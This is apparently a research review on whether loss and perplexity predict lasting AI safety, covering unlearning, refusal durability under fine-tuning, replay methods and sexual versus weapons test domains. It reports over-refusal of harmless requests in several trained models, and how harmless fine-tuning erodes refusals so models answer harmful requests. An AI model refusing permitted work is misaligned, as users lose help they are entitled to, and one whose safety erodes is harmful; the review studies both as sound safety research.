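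The changes in loss and accuracy match much less closely in size than in order. Loss rose about 1.3 times as much on the forget set as on the rest of its cluster, but accuracy fell 2.6 times as much. A researcher who knew only the perplexities would have overestimated the damage to related knowledge relative to the intended removal. Perplexity on the forget set rose almost fivefold, but the model still answered 52.1% of the questions about it correctly, down from 61.4%.

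Gradient ascent also does nothing to protect other subjects, and perplexity on unrelated passages doubled. The relationship between loss and answers could be quite different for a model trained with masking or modules.

Su and colleagues' results help explain the spillover from biology into medicine. Before any unlearning, they tried to predict how much each forget set would damage each set of test passages. The best single predictor was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Damage spread more when the sets were closer. Some clusters were also more vulnerable than others, so a developer removing weapons knowledge would need to measure the loss on each neighbouring subject instead of relying on one general retain set.

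None of the three studies tested refusal. Shilov and colleagues relied on loss because their models were too small for an exam such as WMDP to give meaningful results. Roland and colleagues also relied on loss, apart from a few sample story continuations. Su and colleagues tested knowledge in one of their six settings and perplexity in the rest. The masked and modular models had received no safety training, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. Su and colleagues started with chat models and warn that a model's refusal behaviour could change while its perplexity stays the same.

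## Loss on refusals as a sign that safety will last

Safety training changes how a model answers rather than what it knows, unlike filtering and removal. It often wears off when someone fine-tunes the model again, even on harmless data, so developers want to know in advance whether a model's refusals will last. An obvious candidate for a predictor is refusal loss, which measures how strongly the model predicts the refusals in its training data.

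In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a low refusal loss can be misleading because stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" are easy to learn and equally easy to overwrite. They propose a different loss as a warning sign, namely the original model's perplexity on the safety-trained model's answers.

### Stock refusals as outliers

Zhang and colleagues sent 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests to two chat models and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers to harmless requests and over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

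They call a pattern like this an outlier mode if the answers are nearly the same whatever the request and the original model gives them a much higher perplexity than it gives ordinary answers. Refusal words alone don't make an answer an outlier. An explanation of why a request is dangerous would count as natural if it fits the request and its wording is likely under the original model.

To see how models learn to answer harmful requests, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. In one version, every harmful request had the same refusal as its answer. In another, every harmful request had the same fluent but unrelated sentence. In a third, each had its own safe response. The researchers tracked ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of a model's answer matches a reference answer. Models trained on either fixed answer reached near-perfect overlap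 within about 100 training steps, even on harmful requests not in the training data. Overlap stayed much lower for the model trained on responses written for each request.

The third result is partly a product of the overlap score. A fixed sentence can be reproduced in only one way, but a refusal can be explained well in many, so low overlap doesn't mean the model failed to learn safe behaviour. The comparison between the two fixed sentences is more informative. The model learned the refusal about as quickly as the irrelevant sentence, which suggests that it could learn either without learning much about harm.

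Before any of this training, Zhang and colleagues also computed the loss on each kind of answer to four harmful requests and recorded the gradient of that loss in the model's final layer.

| Answer to be learned | Starting loss (nats) | Size of gradient | Similarity to the fixed-refusal gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same refusal for every request | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| The same arbitrary string for every request | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
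| The same explanation for every request | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| A response written for each request | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

A similarity of 1 means two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The fixed refusal resembles the arbitrary string in its loss and in the size of its gradient. The similarity in direction, 0.30, is weaker evidence because it is only slightly above the figure for the fixed explanation.

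Length could explain some of the differences in loss, as it does with short forum posts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of length, relevance to the request and plausibility under the original model. Four requests is also a very small sample.

### Why a near-zero training loss is weak evidence

A refusal loss close to zero is weak evidence of lasting safety because, as the learning experiment shows, a model can learn an irrelevant sentence just as quickly. A low loss shows that the model can produce the sentence it was trained on, but not that its refusals depend on anything that would survive later training.

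The loss also describes the model only at its current weights, which further fine-tuning changes. Two models with the same refusal loss can therefore differ greatly after the same amount of fine-tuning. Suppose that both start with a loss of 0.01 nats, and that fine-tuning raises the first model's loss to 0.02 and the second's to 3. The first still gives each token of the refusal a typical probability of about 98%, while the second gives each about 5%.

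More training on the same refusals may not help much. Once the loss is almost zero, the gradient is usually small too, so each further pass over the examples barely changes the model. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 50 passes did not stop later harmful fine-tuning from weakening the refusals.

### How long natural refusals last

Zhang and colleagues developed NEST (Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets) to write more natural refusals. They asked a chat model to analyse why a request is harmful and respond accordingly. Chat models often give a stock refusal anyway, so the researchers first made this less likely in two of the three models with a little harmful fine-tuning and an edit based on Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. For Llama-3-8B, this cut the share of answers with a conventional refusal opening from 93.9% to 0.21% and raised the average answer length from 36 words to 117.

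They then trained three base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, using different kinds of safe answer. To test how long the safety lasted, they fine-tuned each model again on 10,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A judge scored the models' answers to harmful AdvBench requests from 1 (safe) to 5, and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful.

| Base model | Harmful-response rate with stock refusals, before and after further training | Harmful-response rate with NEST, before and after | Safe answers kept with stock refusals | Safe answers kept with NEST |
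|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% | 50% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% | 18% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% | 35% | 61% |

The last two columns, calculated here from the published rates, show the share of answers that were not harmful after further training divided by the share before it. On this measure, natural refusals lasted longer in all three models. The results are less consistent when measured by the rise in percentage points, because Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose by 30 points with NEST and 26 with stock refusals, though the NEST model had more safe answers to lose.

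The advantage also held when the further training was on school mathematics. The Llama model's refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST. The NEST model refused 9.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 9.2% for the model trained on stock refusals, so it was not simply refusing everything. This is good evidence for using natural refusals, although they preserved safety only partly, since every model in the main experiment ended up answering more than half of the requests harmfully.

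### Testing perplexity as a predictor

The success of NEST does not show that perplexity can predict which models will stay safe. Zhang and colleagues take answers written by the fine-tuned model and compute the perplexity of each one, given the request, under the original model before safety training.

They compared this perplexity with the rise in the average harm score during further training. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each of the three settings, but only 0.28 when they pooled the settings. They recommend perplexity as a quick way to screen training methods, but caution that it can't replace a direct safety test.

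A developer may care more about the final harmful-response rate than about the rise. A rank correlation can test whether perplexity at least ranks the training methods in the same order as that final rate. It is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Zhang and colleagues do not report rank correlations, so the following figures are calculated here from their published averages.

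Each setting has nine kinds of training answer. "Hard" means stock refusals, "Original" means a chat model's usual answers, and NEST means the natural ones. Each also has a "delay" version, which puts a sentence of the model's ordinary output before the safe answer, and a "deep" version, which uses Qi and colleagues' method of starting a harmful answer and then turning to a refusal. For Qwen2.5-7B, with rank 1 as the lowest value:

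| Training answers | Perplexity | Rank | Harmful-response rate after further training | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5.43 | 8 | 74.83% | 8 | 0 |
| Hard-delay | 8.53 | 9 | 71.29% | 6 | 9 |
| Hard-deep | 3.05 | 7 | 76.35% | 9 | 4 |
| Original | 2.37 | 3 | 63.77% | 4 | 1 |
| Original-delay | 2.19 | 1 | 59.51% | 3 | 4 |
| Original-deep | 2.33 | 2 | 73.80% | 7 | 25 |
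| NEST | 2.52 | 5 | 58.73% | 1 | 16 |
| NEST-delay | 2.46 | 4 | 58.99% | 2 | 4 |
| NEST-deep | 2.61 | 6 | 68.83% | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 64. With nine items, the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 64) / (9 × (9² − 1)) = 1 − 384/720 = 0.47

The same calculation gives 0.53 for Mistral-7B, where the squared differences add up to 56, and 0.30 for Llama-3-8B, where they add up to 83.5. All three correlations are positive, as the outlier account predicts. But with only nine items, a correlation would have to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The nine kinds of answer are also related to one another, which further weakens the evidence.

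Perplexity would have been a poor basis for choosing a method for Qwen. Original-deep had the second-lowest perplexity but the third-highest harmful-response rate. NEST had the lowest harmful-response rate but only the fifth-lowest perplexity.

The straight-line correlation is fragile too. In the Qwen averages, the correlation between perplexity and the rise in harm score is 0.52, but it drops to 0.04 without Hard-delay, which has by far the highest perplexity and the largest rise. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that perplexity works best at moderate to high values, and that lowering it further once it is below about 3 brings no matching gain in retention. Six of the nine Qwen models were already below 3.

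### Low perplexity on harmful answers

Perplexity can also be low because a model gives fluent harmful answers. The original model has had no safety training, so it assigns fairly high probability to direct answers to harmful requests. The results for Hard-deep suggest that this affected the measurements.

| Model trained on Hard-deep | Perplexity | Harmful-response rate after safety training | Harmful-response rate after further training |
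|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.05 | 64.8% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.59 | 77.4% | 82.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.31 | 15.7% | 85.2% |

Perplexity was low for the two models that mostly gave harmful answers and high for the one that initially gave few. For Llama, Hard-deep and NEST had almost identical perplexities, 3.59 and 3.58, but harmful-response rates of 77.4% and 35.1% after safety training.

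An invented example shows how the average can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a model's refusals have a perplexity of 60 and its harmful answers have a perplexity of 3. If 40% of its answers are harmful, the average perplexity is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 3 = 37.2. If 80% are harmful, the average falls to 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 3 = 14.4, so the less safe model looks more natural.

The same problem can inflate the correlation with the *rise* in harm. Llama trained on Hard-deep was already giving harmful answers to most of the requests, so its average harm score had little room to rise and increased by only 0.15 points. That small increase makes the model's low perplexity appear to predict excellent retention of safety.

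A fairer test would compare perplexity only among safe answers. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this in a separate experiment with Alpaca-7B. They sampled 50 answers to each request and used a scoring model to identify the safe ones. They then picked the safe answer with the lowest perplexity, the one with the highest, or a random one, and trained the model to prefer it to a worse answer.

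| Preferred answer | Harmful-response rate after safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-perplexity safe answer | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Random safe answer | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Highest-perplexity safe answer | 12.9% | 65.8% |
| NEST's own selection rule | 13.3% | 60.8% |

This is the best evidence for perplexity as a predictor. The low-perplexity answers gave the worst result at first and the best after further training, so choosing by immediate safety would have been a mistake. The difference between low and high perplexity was 7.2 points, but the advantage over random selection was only 2.3. The results cover one model, with no reported margin of error, and length could still explain some of the effect.

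*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason to train a model on its own safe answers. The paper uses the KL divergence, an average difference in log-probability, to measure how far the training answers depart from the model's usual ones. If a safety filter accepts a share α of the model's answers to a request, any set of training answers that all pass the filter has a divergence of at least −ln α. Only the model's own accepted answers, in their original proportions, reach this minimum. When α is 0.1, the minimum is 2.30 nats for a whole answer.

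Sampling accepted answers directly can be slow if the model rarely refuses, so Lee and colleagues added an instruction to refuse when generating the data. For Qwen3-1.7B, their method cut the harmful-response rate on the HarmBench test from 52.7% to 28.7%, compared with 38.5% for training on direct refusals. Training on direct refusals did better on the StrongREJECT test (5.8% against 9.6%), but it also made the model refuse 61.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 2.0% for their method. These results are for safety straight after training, so they support using natural answers but don't show that the effect lasts.

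Incoherent answers create the opposite problem. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned chat models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some models then answered harmful requests with a single character. These answers had high perplexity under GPT-2, an older model, and the judge often labelled them unsafe although they contained no harmful information. Perplexity and the measured harmful-response rate therefore rose together partly because of judge error, so a correlation between the two should be checked against the answers themselves.

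### Which safety examples a model forgets first

An average refusal loss can also hide large differences between requests. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tracked individual safety examples while they fine-tuned a model on film reviews, school mathematics or news articles, with up to 20% harmful data mixed in. They counted an example as forgotten if the model answered it safely at the start but gave a harmful answer at any later checkpoint.

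Adding harmful data roughly doubled the number of forgotten examples. But many of the same examples were forgotten at every level of harmful data, and the forgotten examples also overlapped substantially between tasks. Some refusals therefore seem fragile under many kinds of fine-tuning.

Suppose a safety set has 1,000 refusals with a loss of 0.01 nats each. If fine-tuning raises the loss on 100 of them to 2.01 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by 0.20 nats. The average would rise by the same amount if the loss on every refusal went up by 0.20. In the first case the model might now answer 100 harmful requests, while in the second it might still refuse them all. Loss can rise unevenly like this when fine-tuning affects some harm categories more than others, so a researcher should look at the distribution of losses as well as the average.

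Chen, Han and colleagues found that the loss on the vulnerable examples was often more sensitive to changes in the weights. This suggests a better question than how low the loss is: how much does it rise when the weights move a little? They write the sensitivity of a group of examples as

ℓ(θ + ε) − ℓ(θ)

where ℓ is the loss on the group, θ is the model's weights and ε is a small change chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. The two invented models with equal refusal losses of 0.01 nats could differ greatly on this measure.

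Their training method reduces both the loss and this sensitivity, giving more weight to whichever group is doing worse. After fine-tuning on film reviews with 10% harmful data, the harmful-response rate was 20.0% with the full method, 26.4% without the division into groups, and 32.9% with ordinary safety training. With no harmful data, the method reduced the rate from 23.1% to 12.4%. These results give sensitivity some practical support, but the researchers used it to train models and did not test how well it predicts the harmful-response rate of models trained in other ways.

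Chen, Han and colleagues identified the vulnerable examples with a Llama model, but the same groups also helped when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. After five passes of fine-tuning, Qwen's harmful-response rate was 22.1%, compared with 33.1% for ordinary safety training.

Refusals might also disappear for other reasons. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the problem to damage to an internal mechanism that directs harmful requests towards refusals. It also lists earlier explanations based on unusual training examples, aggressive training settings and the shape of the loss around the model's weights. These explanations could all be partly right. For example, an outlier refusal might be fragile because its loss rises steeply when the weights change.

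### Replaying safety examples

A developer can keep teaching safety during later fine-tuning, which is called replay, instead of predicting whether it will last. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added different kinds of safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. With 50 safety examples, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than safe answers that complied with the request in some way.

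This doesn't necessarily contradict the outlier account, because the comparison is different. A language model wrote the safe responses in their dataset, so the refusals were not necessarily one stock sentence. They also mixed the examples into the fine-tuning, whereas Zhang and colleagues taught refusals first and then stopped. A response that is easy to learn could work well as long as training keeps repeating it.

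The number of safety examples mattered more than which ones were chosen. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, Pham and colleagues measured a score of 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones and 0.57 with 1,000. Choosing refusals evenly across harm categories reduced the score from 1.48 to 1.19 with 150 examples, but only from 0.57 to 0.53 with 1,000. They also found that adding too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests.

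*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes one replay method that blocks weight changes that would raise the loss on stored safety examples. Another uses the stored examples to make the model match the earlier, safety-trained model's logits, which are the scores it gave to every possible next token before the software converted them into probabilities.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the effects of training on safe answers and matching logits. They fine-tuned chat models on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. During each task, they added the same 500 stored examples, of which 350 were refusals of harmful requests and 150 were helpful answers to harmless ones. The training loss was

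task loss + β × loss on stored answers + α × squared difference in logits

where setting α or β to 0 switches off that part. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful-response rate | Mistral: over-refusal on XSTest | Llama: harmful-response rate | Llama: over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
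| Stored answers only | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Matching logits only | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Training on the stored answers directly lowers the refusal loss, and it almost eliminated harmful answers. But it also made both models refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado do not report the losses themselves, so their results can't show how closely refusal loss tracked either change. A developer who watched only refusal loss could miss this over-refusal, because that loss is measured only on harmful requests. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples reduced over-refusal on a harder test by 11 to 15 points in two task orders, but raised the harmful-response rate by 1 to 6 points.

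Matching logits kept each model close to its original behaviour, which was desirable only if that behaviour was safe. Llama remained fairly safe, but Mistral still gave harmful answers to nearly half of the requests. Likewise, low perplexity under an original model is a good sign only where that model's answers are acceptable.

The order of the tasks also made a large difference. Without replay, Llama's final harmful-response rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across six orders of the same three tasks. All six runs started from the same model, so refusal loss measured beforehand could not have predicted which run would end up the least safe.

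## Sexual material and weapons compared as test domains

A limited search found no study that measures a model's loss on both sexual text and weapons text and reports how often the model refuses requests about each. This holds for pretraining, fine-tuning, compression and merging (averaging the weights of two models). One likely reason is that different researchers work on the two subjects. Pretraining filters most often target hateful text and explicit sexual content, according to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026). Researchers who remove knowledge from models, however, tend to choose technical subjects, as Roland and colleagues did.

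The closest comparison of loss with behaviour in model compression uses computer code. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) studies models made up of many sub-networks, called experts, only some of which are used for each token. Deleting a random half of the experts in a Qwen model improved its perplexity on unseen code from 5.38 to 4.82, but the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell by 57.9 points. Formatting may explain part of the apparent improvement, since the original model did badly on chat text without the usual markers. If the same pattern occurred with weapons text, loss would make a badly damaged model look slightly more dangerous than the original.

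### How the two domains differ

Sexual text is common enough on the web to measure easily. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) searched about 5.8 million pages, from a random 1% of the files in a late-2020 release of Common Crawl, for words from a list drawn from adult websites. They found at least one of these words on 2.36% of pages, three or more on 1.36%, and ten or more on 0.73%. They did not count weapons pages. Instructions for making prohibited weapons are presumably much rarer, so a researcher may struggle to collect enough of them for a reliable loss.

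Sexual material and weapons text also differ in vocabulary. Explicit pages repeat a fairly small set of words, and the web pages in C4 were filtered with a list of such words. Weapons text mixes rare technical names with everyday language, so a word list would probably find only some of it.

Developers have disagreed about which sexual content to allow. In tests by Xie and colleagues in 2024, Claude and Gemini models refused nearly all ten requests for advice on adult topics, and most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused most of them. GPT-4o answered most of them but refused all ten requests for erotica. This matched a policy OpenAI had published that May, which allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica. A fall in refusals of sexual requests can therefore reflect a deliberate change of policy.

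People probably agree more about the most destructive weapons, but not about the legitimate science close to them. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biological research prompts and scores them with Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of legitimate ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 despite refusing about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts of any model tested, yet its score was close to zero.

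Lastly, developers object to erotica because of the text itself, but to weapons material because of the dangerous knowledge it conveys. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, researchers removed selected weights from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after which more of its answers looked like harmful content but gave no usable information. Such an answer about a weapon is nearly harmless, but text that only imitates erotica is still objectionable. When the researchers asked for a poem praising the Holocaust, where the harm is also in the text, the edited model condemned the genocide instead.

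| | Sexual material | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Amount on the web | Easy to find | Harmful instructions presumably rare |
| Vocabulary | Distinctive in explicit pages | Part technical, part ordinary |
| Agreement that it is disallowed | Strong for abuse, weak for adult topics | Probably strong for mass-casualty weapons, weaker for related science |
| Main source of harm | The text itself | The knowledge it conveys |
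| What low document loss suggests | The model could write such text | The model may know the subject, or only the style |

Document loss is therefore a more direct measure of what a model could produce in the sexual domain than in the weapons domain. This is of limited use, because many developers would tolerate a model that could write erotica as long as it declined to. They have a stronger reason to want knowledge of weapons removed, but average loss is a less reliable measure of whether that knowledge is gone.

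### A perplexity filter on web pages

Luccioni and Viviano also tested whether perplexity could identify undesirable pages. Developers sometimes train a language model on a high-quality source such as Wikipedia, compute its perplexity on each web page, and discard the pages with the highest values. Luccioni and Viviano sorted their pages by perplexity into three equal groups and measured how much sexual and hateful content each contained. They detected hate speech with a word list and two classifiers, HateSonar and DELIMIT.

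| Method of flagging pages | Flagged in the lowest-perplexity third | Flagged in the highest-perplexity third | Share of all flagged pages that are in the highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more sexual words | 0.08% | 1.98% | 90% |
| Three or more sexual words | 0.42% | 3.11% | 76% |
| Three or more hate words | 6.19% | 8.26% | 43% |
| HateSonar | 3.47% | 5.09% | 42% |
| DELIMIT | 5.77% | 5.66% | 36% |

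The last column, calculated here from the published rates, gives the share of each kind of page that a filter would catch if it deleted the highest-perplexity third of all pages. Deleting a third of the pages at random would catch 33% of each kind. The filter would work well for explicit sexual pages but be little better than chance for some kinds of hate speech.

A high perplexity here means only that a page is unlike the high-quality text. Pages with ten or more explicit words may often be lists of video titles and search terms, which look nothing like an encyclopedia. HateSonar, by contrast, flagged debates about racial supremacy, which people can write in ordinary sentences. Weapons instructions written like a chemistry textbook could likewise have quite low perplexity and pass through the filter, though Luccioni and Viviano did not test this. The measurements also contain errors, since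 word lists for hate speech flag many harmless pages, and many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were adult content that mentioned violence against ethnic groups.

A researcher who tested a perplexity filter only on sexual content would probably conclude that it detects undesirable text well, but the same filter would look almost useless on hate speech.

### Refusals by category

Refusal tests use narrower categories than "sexual" and "weapons", and averaging all the sexual categories together would hide the differences between them. Across the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024, sexual crimes were among the three categories that models refused most, along with harassment and child-related crimes. On average, models complied with only 9% to 11% of requests in these categories. The category on which developers disagreed was advice on adult topics, which is also sexual.

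In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that accept images as well as text, child sexual exploitation and self-harm drew the strongest refusals from nearly all model families. Indiscriminate weapons, violent crimes and sex-related crimes also raised refusal rates, but by less. On this evidence, models do not consistently refuse sexual material more than weapons content, or the reverse.

Fine-tuning affects categories unevenly. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) used HEx-PHI, a test with 30 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, which include adult content but not weapons. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.22% of requests, or about four, all of them about malware, political campaigning or privacy violations. Training it on conversations between patients and doctors raised the rate to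 38.85%. Harmful answers increased in every category, including adult content, with the largest increases in malware, fraud and political campaigning.

Farn and colleagues then averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, which reduced the rate to 4.06% without hurting performance on the medical task. However, some merging methods did not improve some categories. Farn and colleagues did not report loss on text from each category, so the experiment cannot show whether loss would have identified the categories that stayed unsafe.

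### A guard model and very small samples

A more recent study has categories for both sexual content and chemical and biological harm, but it tests guard models rather than chatbots. A guard model is a classifier that checks the inputs or outputs of another model. WildGuard, for example, reads a request and an answer and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether the answer is harmful. Farn and colleagues used WildGuard as their judge.

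In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned WildGuard on 2,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They sent it harmful requests from four test sets and used another guard model to judge its outputs. Its harmful-response rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% overall. The rate rose from 10% to 30% in one sexual category and from 0% to 6.2% in the chemical and biological category.

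The samples are far too small to show that fine-tuning weakens safety on sexual content more than on weapons. The published rates match whole numbers of requests out of 10 or 16. At 10 requests each, the ten categories with rates in multiples of 10% add up to 7 harmful results before fine-tuning and 13 after, which agrees with the 7% and 13% that Hossain and colleagues report for JailbreakBench, one of the test sets. The 95% intervals below use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

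| Category | Harmful results before | 95% interval | Harmful results after | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual/adult content | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Sexual content | 2 of 16 | 3–36% | 3 of 16 | 7–43% |
| Chemical/biological | 0 of 16 | 0–19% | 1 of 16 | 1–28% |

The intervals overlap heavily. Because both versions of WildGuard received the same requests, a better test uses only the requests whose result changed. Suppose exactly two changed in the first category, both from safe to harmful. If changes in either direction were equally likely, two changes would go the same way half the time. Even if every change went in the same direction, at least six would be needed for the result to be significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 30%, a researcher comparing two separate samples would need about 62 requests in each.

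The overall rise is more convincing because it is based on roughly 390 requests. But the published rates rose in only 11 of the 22 categories and fell in two, whereas Hossain and colleagues mention rises in 14.

It is also unclear what counts as a "harmful response" from a classifier. In a separate test on 20 harmful prompts, Hossain and colleagues searched the guard models' outputs for signs of refusal or compliance, as they might with a chatbot. Even before fine-tuning, 65% of WildGuard's outputs and 90% of LlamaGuard's showed neither, which is unsurprising because these models are built to print labels. The category results are therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer.

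SORRY-Bench has the same sample size problem, since each category has ten requests. Averaging over 56 models smooths out differences between models, but every model receives the same ten requests. If two of those requests are unusually easy to refuse, the category average will be misleading however many models are tested.

### Floor effects

Hossain and colleagues suggest that WildGuard's original training covered chemical and biological harm better than other subjects, which would explain why that category barely moved. Another possible explanation is a floor effect. A harmful-response rate cannot fall below zero, and a small test will often measure zero when the true rate is slightly higher, so safety can weaken without changing the test result.

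In the invented example below, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 3.86 in all three domains. The odds are the probability of a harmful answer divided by the probability of a safe one.

| Chance of a harmful answer before | Chance after | Rise in log-probability | Chance that a test of 16 requests finds no harmful answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 1.10 nats | 0.3% |
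| 2% | 7.3% | 1.29 nats | 30% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.34 nats | 74% |

The first row matches the published rise for sexual/adult content. A weapons domain like the one in the last row would probably show no harmful answers, even though fine-tuning changed the odds just as much. The log-probability of giving a harmful answer rises by a similar amount in every row, so a measure based on it could detect the change. Compliance loss averaged over a long answer might still miss it, for the reason given in the 100-token example.

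*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) provides a real example of the opposite extreme, where models do not refuse at all. It compares original prompts with rewritten versions, using 658 pairs in which the rewritten prompt drew no detectable refusal. The log-probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." averaged −24.5 nats on the original prompts and −8.4 on the rewritten ones, and was higher on the rewritten prompt in 99.7% of pairs. The sentence had typically become about ten million times more likely, but at around one chance in 4,300 it was still too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

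Loss can reveal a change in a model before it shows up in behaviour, which is a strong argument for using loss alongside refusal tests. But such a change does not always matter. If the chance of a harmful answer rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, hardly any users will ever see one.

The same experiment makes refusal loss harder to compare between domains. The refusal sentence has seven tokens, so the same model's loss on it was about 3.50 nats per token after the original prompts and 1.20 after the rewritten ones. If rewriting a prompt can change refusal loss by 2.3 nats per token, a difference in loss between ten sexual requests and ten weapons requests could easily come from their wording.

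There is very little evidence about how much refusal loss varies between domains. Zhang and colleagues measured it on four harmful requests, without separating them by subject. A stock refusal may also be a better reference in some domains than others. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, reports what share of a model's safe answers contain refusal phrases. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share was 77.7% for sexual and vulgar content and 70.7% for violence and terrorism. The other safe answers took forms such as a warning or a correction. In a domain where models usually respond in those ways, loss on a stock refusal could be high even when the model behaves safely.

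A useful measurement would therefore score the same refusals in every domain, use many differently worded requests, and compare each domain's loss after fine-tuning with its loss before.

### Changes that spread between domains

Using one domain to represent the rest would be reasonable if refusals in all domains rose and fell together, and to some extent they do. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) collected a chat model's refusals in one domain and trained the model to make them less likely, which in effect raised refusal loss in that domain. They then measured refusal rates in seven domains, four of which are shown here.

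| Model | Refusals targeted | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 67% | 94% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Cybersecurity | 6% | 64% | 94.5% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | Safety | 10% | 36.6% | 39.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen 7B | None | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | Cybersecurity | 10% | 91% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | Safety | 13% | 18.3% | 62% | 71% |

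Weakening refusals in "safety", a broad category drawn from several general tests of harmful requests, almost eliminated cybersecurity refusals in both models. In Mistral, it reduced cybersecurity refusals by 57 points, about as much as it reduced "safety" refusals. Weakening cybersecurity refusals had a much smaller effect on "safety" refusals.

Mushtaq and colleagues also tracked how far Qwen's probabilities for the first token of its answer moved from those of the original model. As training on the "safety" domain continued, the difference grew in the other domains too. This is some evidence that token probabilities can reveal effects spreading between domains, although none of the seven domains was specifically about sexual material or weapons. Adding refusal examples from the other domains to the training repaired much, but not all, of the damage. Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity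 recovered fully, while those on bias reached only 56.5%.

Strengthening refusals in one category can likewise strengthen them in others. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes weight edits meant to increase refusals in a single category of SORRY-Bench. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, an edit for sexual content raised refusals of sexual requests from 55% to 95%, but an edit for crime also raised them to 85%. The edit for sexual content raised refusals on crime from 63.9% to 92.2%, almost as much as the edit for crime did. The effects are large, although the sexual category seems to have only about 20 requests. They could partly be due to the model becoming more willing to refuse anything.

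Results from the guard model suggest the same thing, but more weakly. Hossain and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with a penalty that protected WildGuard's ability to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The prompts they used for this included biological weapons and illegal firearms but, by their description, no sexual material. Harmful results in the two sexual categories still fell from 6 of 26 with ordinary fine-tuning to 2 of 26 with the penalty.

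Sexual requests could therefore serve as an early warning for a general loss of refusals. Models often refuse them less firmly than requests about chemical weapons, so the refusal rate can change more. But results in one domain are not reliable enough to replace tests in the others. In Mistral, refusals fell by two points on bias and by 61 on cybersecurity, so a developer who monitored only bias would have missed the much larger drop.

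A model's loss on sexual text is an even weaker guide to other domains than its refusals of sexual requests. Refusals seem to depend partly on something the domains share, whereas knowledge of weapons does not depend on knowledge of erotica. Filtering pornography out of the training data could raise the loss on sexual text considerably and leave the model's knowledge of explosives intact. Training a model to accept requests for erotica might weaken its refusals about weapons without changing its loss on weapons text.

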